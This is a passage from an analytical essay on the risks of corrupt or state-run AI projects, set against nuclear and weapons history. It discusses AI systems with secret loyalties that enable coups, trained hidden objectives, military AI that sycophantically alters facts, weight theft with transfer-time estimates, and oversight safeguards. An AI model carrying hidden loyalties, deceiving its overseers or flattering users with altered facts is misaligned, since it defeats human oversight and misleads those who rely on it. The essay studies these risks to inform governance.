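The answer also depends on how dangerous someone thinks a careful project would be. If h is already 0.5, it can at most double, so the overall risk cannot rise if p is halved. People who expect even the best laboratories to lose control of advanced AI therefore have more reason to welcome an incompetent project, while those who think good safety work would nearly always succeed should worry more about losing it.

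Corruption could plausibly cut p by 90% in a country like Libya, where the nuclear staff could not use the equipment their government bought. A cut that large is less plausible in a large country with good engineers and plenty of chips, where the earlier evidence suggests corruption is more likely to delay a project. A delay might also lower h if other laboratories work out better safety methods meanwhile, but the late project would still have to adopt them. The Soviet nuclear industry had seven years to learn from Three Mile Island before the accident at Chernobyl.

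A better argument for state control is that a government can impose safety measures that a company would resist. After 1986 the Soviet authorities fitted the RBMKs with extra neutron absorbers and a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds. They also put a display of the rod margin in the control room and required two keys to switch off the emergency protection. A government can order changes like these and accept the lost output, while a company may fear that its competitors will overtake it. OpenAI said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A company that believes this may still be reluctant to slow down alone.

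But Soviet engineers had proposed many of these improvements years before the explosion, and the government made them only afterwards. Chernobyl's Unit 4 broke many of the written safety rules in force when it was designed, but officials approved it anyway. The ministries that wanted the electricity were more powerful than the inspectors, so nobody could enforce the rules against the state's own project.

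A government also doesn't have to own a laboratory to make it safer. Australia plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, and American regulators imposed new requirements on private nuclear plants after Three Mile Island. A regulator can shut down a private company's project without admitting that the government built something dangerous. A state-run project would need inspectors with full clearance who could stop a training run without asking the ministry that runs the project.

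## Effects on rivals, theft and control of the state

A state-run AI project can do harm without having an accident. A foreign government may overestimate it and rush to build something stronger, an employee may sell its model, or its leaders may use it to take over their own country. Any of these could happen with a corrupt project, even one well behind the frontier.

### Racing against a rival who isn't racing

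A government has less reason to hurry if a rival's AI project is failing. But it can slow down for that reason only if it knows about the failure, and secrecy hides failures as well as successes.

The United States began its atomic bomb project out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. German chemists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to support American research. In June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full bomb programme. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Leslie Groves took over the American project that September, so most of its $2 billion was spent after Germany had made that decision.

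In autumn 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned from a British colleague that Germany had no bomb programme. He resigned, and the authorities threatened to deport him if he told the others why. He was the only scientist to leave for this reason, though others had access to similar information. The scientists' original fear of a German bomb had been reasonable, but the project continued after Germany had given up on building one. After Hiroshima, Stalin made a Soviet bomb his highest priority, so the project helped to start an arms race with the Soviet Union.

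The "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, was a bigger mistake. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, and the Gaither Report, an official American study, warned that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about 40.

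Secrecy on both sides prolonged the mistaken belief in a missile gap. Khrushchev could bluff because outsiders could not count his missiles. In Washington, Army and Navy analysts had doubted the gap, but the officials who believed in it dismissed their objections. Officials classified the new estimate above top secret, so few people could read it. The United States did not slow its missile programme after learning the truth.

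Soviet leaders made a similar error about biological weapons. They expanded their illegal programme partly because they assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty, but President Nixon had announced the end of the American programme in 1969. Governments also underestimate their rivals' weapons programmes. American officials expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and foreign intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme.

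Corruption can make a rival's project even harder to judge, because the reports a spy steals may be false. Anyone who read what Hussein Kamel told Saddam in autumn 1990 would have believed Iraq was about to have a bomb.

### Does a race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would endanger the country that started it. For the sake of argument, they accept two beliefs that lead people to favour racing: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act mainly to survive.

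If both are true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it finishes. Losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would also be disastrous, and a race leaves less time to work out how to control it. Even if its makers kept control, a handful of them would have more power than their own country's courts and legislature.

A country might avoid an attack if its rival did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no reason to race. The country might also hide its project, though Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work for something so large. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

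They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each government would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Their example gives a government these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Holding back is better whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11%, so a government needs only a little trust in its rival.

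People who think the United States needs a lead would dispute the payoffs. Aschenbrenner, for example, wants a lead partly because a country that is well ahead has room to slow down for safety. Others think a race is inevitable and that relying on cooperation with China is naive. If falling behind a racing rival is worth −20 instead of 0, holding back makes sense only when q is above 72%. If winning alone is worth more than 10, racing is better whatever the rival does.

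A corrupt rival changes the result again. Assume the −20 still applies, but the rival's project would fail four times in five, and a failure would leave everyone as well off as if the rival had held back. Holding back against a racing rival is then worth 4 on average, compared with 1.8 for racing, so the government should hold back even if it is certain the rival is racing. But if it does not know about the corruption, it will still use the −20 and may well decide to race.

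Katzke and Futerman's argument is persuasive to people who accept both of its assumptions. It is weaker if AI strengthens armies gradually, because neither side would then face sudden defeat. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering military AI in general would probably fail, since the same systems have civilian uses.

China may not be racing to build AGI. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post introducing a Chinese military article, reports a prevailing expert view that China is not pursuing AGI. China's AI plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading the use of AI throughout the economy. The plan is evidence of public policy, but a published plan would not mention a secret project.

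### What outsiders could find out

A frontier project is hard to hide from rivals because it needs data centres that satellites can photograph, a lot of electricity, and chips that somebody has to sell. Rivals may also notice if well-known researchers suddenly stop publishing. Armed forces reveal a lot themselves, too. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published openly in 2023 and 2024.

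These clues show how much a government is spending and what it wants, but not whether the project works. A half-empty data centre has the same cooling equipment as a busy one. A project could also improve quickly without building anything new. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an example in which algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, but a company uses its own AI to speed up the research and the rate rises to ninefold. An outsider who assumed the normal rate would underestimate the company's algorithms by a factor of three after one year and nine after two.

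Satellite imagery is therefore more useful for ruling out a strong project than for confirming one. Even ruling one out would become harder if developers learned to train frontier models on far fewer chips, or on chips spread across many small sites.

Inspectors could find out more, but governments worry about what else inspectors would learn. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms-control agreements are rare. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a country is keeping its promise without making the country easier to attack. A government that has exaggerated its AI has another reason to refuse inspections, because they would reveal how weak the project was. Khrushchev could not have kept up his bluff about Soviet missiles if Americans had been inspecting the missile sites.

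### Selling the model

Katzke and Futerman list bribery as one way a rival could obtain a model's weights. Most of the atomic spies of the 1940s acted out of political conviction, so they gave their information to one country. A corrupt employee might instead sell the weights to anyone who could pay, including criminals.

Secrecy reduces the risk of theft by limiting how many people could sell the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of selling them in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance of at least one sale is about 39%, and with ten it is about 10%. If corruption raises each person's chance to 3%, ten people pose about the same risk as 30 people at 1%. A corrupt project could still leak less than an honest one if it gave far fewer people access, but its guards and auditors might also take bribes.

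The best-known precedent for selling a state's secret technology is the network of A.Q. Khan. Khan worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the 1970s, took designs home to Pakistan and became a leading figure in its nuclear programme. He bought parts through foreign middlemen to get around export controls, and he and some of the middlemen later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. He later said the authorities had known about the sales. The government denied this, and it remains unclear how much was private corruption and how much was state policy.

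Model weights are much easier to move than centrifuges. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte portable drive and take about 22 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Limiting a laboratory's outgoing traffic to one megabit per second would stretch the transfer to three months and give guards more time to notice it, but would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

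Model weights are also easier to use than the centrifuges that Libya left in their crates. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, foreign officials could remove the equipment. If a state had bought model weights instead, officials could never be sure they had found every copy, and the buyer could sell copies while keeping its own.

A stolen model becomes outdated as other developers improve theirs, and a buyer can't learn from it how to build the next one. Buyers also have little reason to pay for a state's model if it is no better than the ones anyone can download free. Theft is therefore one case where a less capable project is less dangerous, unless the government has trained its model for something unusual, such as attacking particular power stations.

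A dishonest official could also sell a customer remote access to the model. The project could cut the customer off once it found out, but it might take longer to notice this than a stolen copy, since no large file would leave the building.

Better protection against theft does not remove the danger from rivals. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival can keep up if its spies can steal the results, but has more reason to attack if they cannot. A leak to a rival government might therefore make war less likely, but a leak to criminals would not.

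### Taking control at home

Soldiers can refuse to join a coup, and officials can refuse to work for whoever wins. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help someone overcome such resistance. A ruler could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which would appear only after the armed forces had started using them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack military equipment or design new weapons.

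A single national project would make it easier to use AI to take control of the state. If nobody else understood AI as well, outsiders could not reliably check the project's systems for hidden loyalties. If the project used its own AI to check them, that AI could share the same loyalty. With several projects, a government could use one developer's AI to watch another's. A single project would also face no competitive pressure to share its best models. Forethought accepts that centralisation could improve security and reduce racing, but recommends avoiding it unless other risks make it necessary.

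Nobody has carried out a coup like this. Forethought's scenarios involve AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and cyberattack. Researchers have trained hidden objectives into models, but Forethought judged in 2025 that this deception was still basic and easy to detect.

For a coup, though, the AI only has to beat the ruler's opponents at home, who may have nothing comparable. A national laboratory two years behind the foreign frontier could still have the best AI in the country, especially if the government had shut down its private competitors. Some of the uses Forethought describes, such as surveillance, censorship and targeting political opponents, also don't require superhuman strategic ability. The facial-recognition software that Chinese authorities bought after local unrest seems to have worked, though it was far from a general-purpose frontier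 model.

The same danger exists in companies. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects, including chief executives, are the people most likely to introduce secret loyalties. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to a model that the company has not released. Customers and journalists cannot see what such a model can do. Regulation often misses internal use too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that developers' obligations mostly begin when they release a system to outsiders.

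Stix and colleagues wrote about companies, but they note that many of their concerns would remain if a government took over or merged those companies. A chief executive planning a coup would have to worry that an employee might tell the government. A state-run project could be worse in this respect, because its leaders may already control the police and can make it a crime to talk about the work.

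### AI in place of generals

Dictators often have to choose between able officers and loyal ones, and AI might seem to offer both ability and loyalty. Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the purges of Chinese generals and the military's growing use of AI both come from Xi Jinping's desire to control an army whose competence he does not fully trust.

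In January 2026, China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, lost its last two leaders with substantial operational experience when Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli came under investigation. Of the six members Xi appointed in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remained, and he had spent his career enforcing party discipline. In July, Xi told a Politburo study session that the armed forces should gradually build an "intelligent military system" (Varma 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*).

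The military's official newspaper, the People's Liberation Army Daily, regularly publishes articles saying that human commanders must have the final say. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles for key phrases and found 45 that made this point in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period. For every 100 articles about AI, the number defending human command rose from about 4.7 to 6.1, so most of the increase came from the newspaper writing more about AI.

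This evidence does not show that Xi has decided to replace his commanders. The newspaper publishes the official line, and Lim says its articles cannot reveal what officers privately believe. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* also suggests that if corruption among senior officers continues, China's military leaders could turn to AI-assisted command to get around disloyalty. It lists unreliable systems and a shortage of trustworthy data as obstacles.

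Replacing a dishonest general with AI would not correct the false reports that the AI relies on. The Runway, an Australian air force website, summarises an argument that political pressure distorts the data used by the Chinese military's AI. If units exaggerate their readiness, the AI will plan with forces that do not exist. The AI may also flatter its user. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that a Chinese military newspaper described models altering facts to suit their users' biases as a "severe threat". A ruler who has removed the officers most able to contradict him would be especially vulnerable to this.

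According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement would not necessarily stop Xi from bypassing his generals, since he could be the human involved.

### Safeguards, and who would enforce them

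*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules for an American government project without taking a position on whether there should be one. Technical teams would report dangerous abilities at regular intervals, after each preset increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. Urgent warnings would go to the president and the project's leaders at the same time. American intelligence agencies have had a similar system since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

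Someone who disagreed with a safety decision could take the case to a panel of experts outside their chain of command. Another person could present the case for them to keep them anonymous. The panel would have to try to settle the dispute, not just record the complaint.

Any technical employee could also halt a training run for the first hour or so, with more senior approval needed for a longer pause. This could work even if most people are timid. If ten people notice a danger and each has a 30% chance of stopping the run, somebody will stop it about 97% of the time. But if fear reduces each person's chance to 2%, that falls to about 18%. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could misuse the power, which is one reason for requiring senior approval for longer pauses.

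Finally, a civilian board of technical experts would need a supermajority to approve each major stage, such as training a larger model or letting staff use it. Congress would make its decisions binding. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks. Earlier state projects suggest how these safeguards might help and how they might fail:

| Safeguard | Where it might have helped | How it could fail |
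|---|---|---|
| **Independent panel for dissent** | On the A-12, one superior could not have dismissed Gary Christle's cost warning by himself | The project's director picks the panel |
| **Staff can halt the work** | Engineers who knew about the RBMK's shutdown fault could have stopped the reactors until someone fixed it | Staff lose pay for stopping, like the Leningrad operators who feared for their bonuses |
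| **Board with binding powers** | The Soviet nuclear regulator could have resisted the ministries that wanted electricity | The government appoints loyal members or ignores the board |
| **Qualified auditors** | Saddam could have learned that his scientists were hiding delays | Auditors take bribes or fear reporting bad news |

A corrupt government could easily set up every body in the table and staff each with people who would never use its powers. Forethought says its remedies are meant for democracies and that a powerful leader could remove many of them. It still expects the remedies to help, partly because some leaders may try to seize power only if they get an easy chance.

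A dictator might want some of these safeguards, because the project's director could build AI loyal to himself. That gives the dictator good reason to use several suppliers and pay auditors to look for hidden loyalties. Beria was similarly suspicious of what his scientists told him. But auditors who answer only to the dictator cannot protect anyone else from him.

Democratic governments can evade oversight too. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing a special inspector general, but government lawyers could obstruct one, as they did in the JEDI inquiry. She offers the agency that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities as one model for the project's board. The president nominates the agency's five members, the Senate has to confirm them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. These rules make it harder for one person to fill the board with friends, if the Senate is willing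 to reject nominees.

Small rule changes may help even where favouritism is common, as the 2007 reforms at China's scientific academies seem to have done. A secret AI project could likewise publish its board members' names and require a two-thirds vote to appoint them, without revealing anything about its models. But the academies were trying to prevent ordinary favours between colleagues. A board that tried to halt a project the country's ruler badly wanted would face far more pressure.
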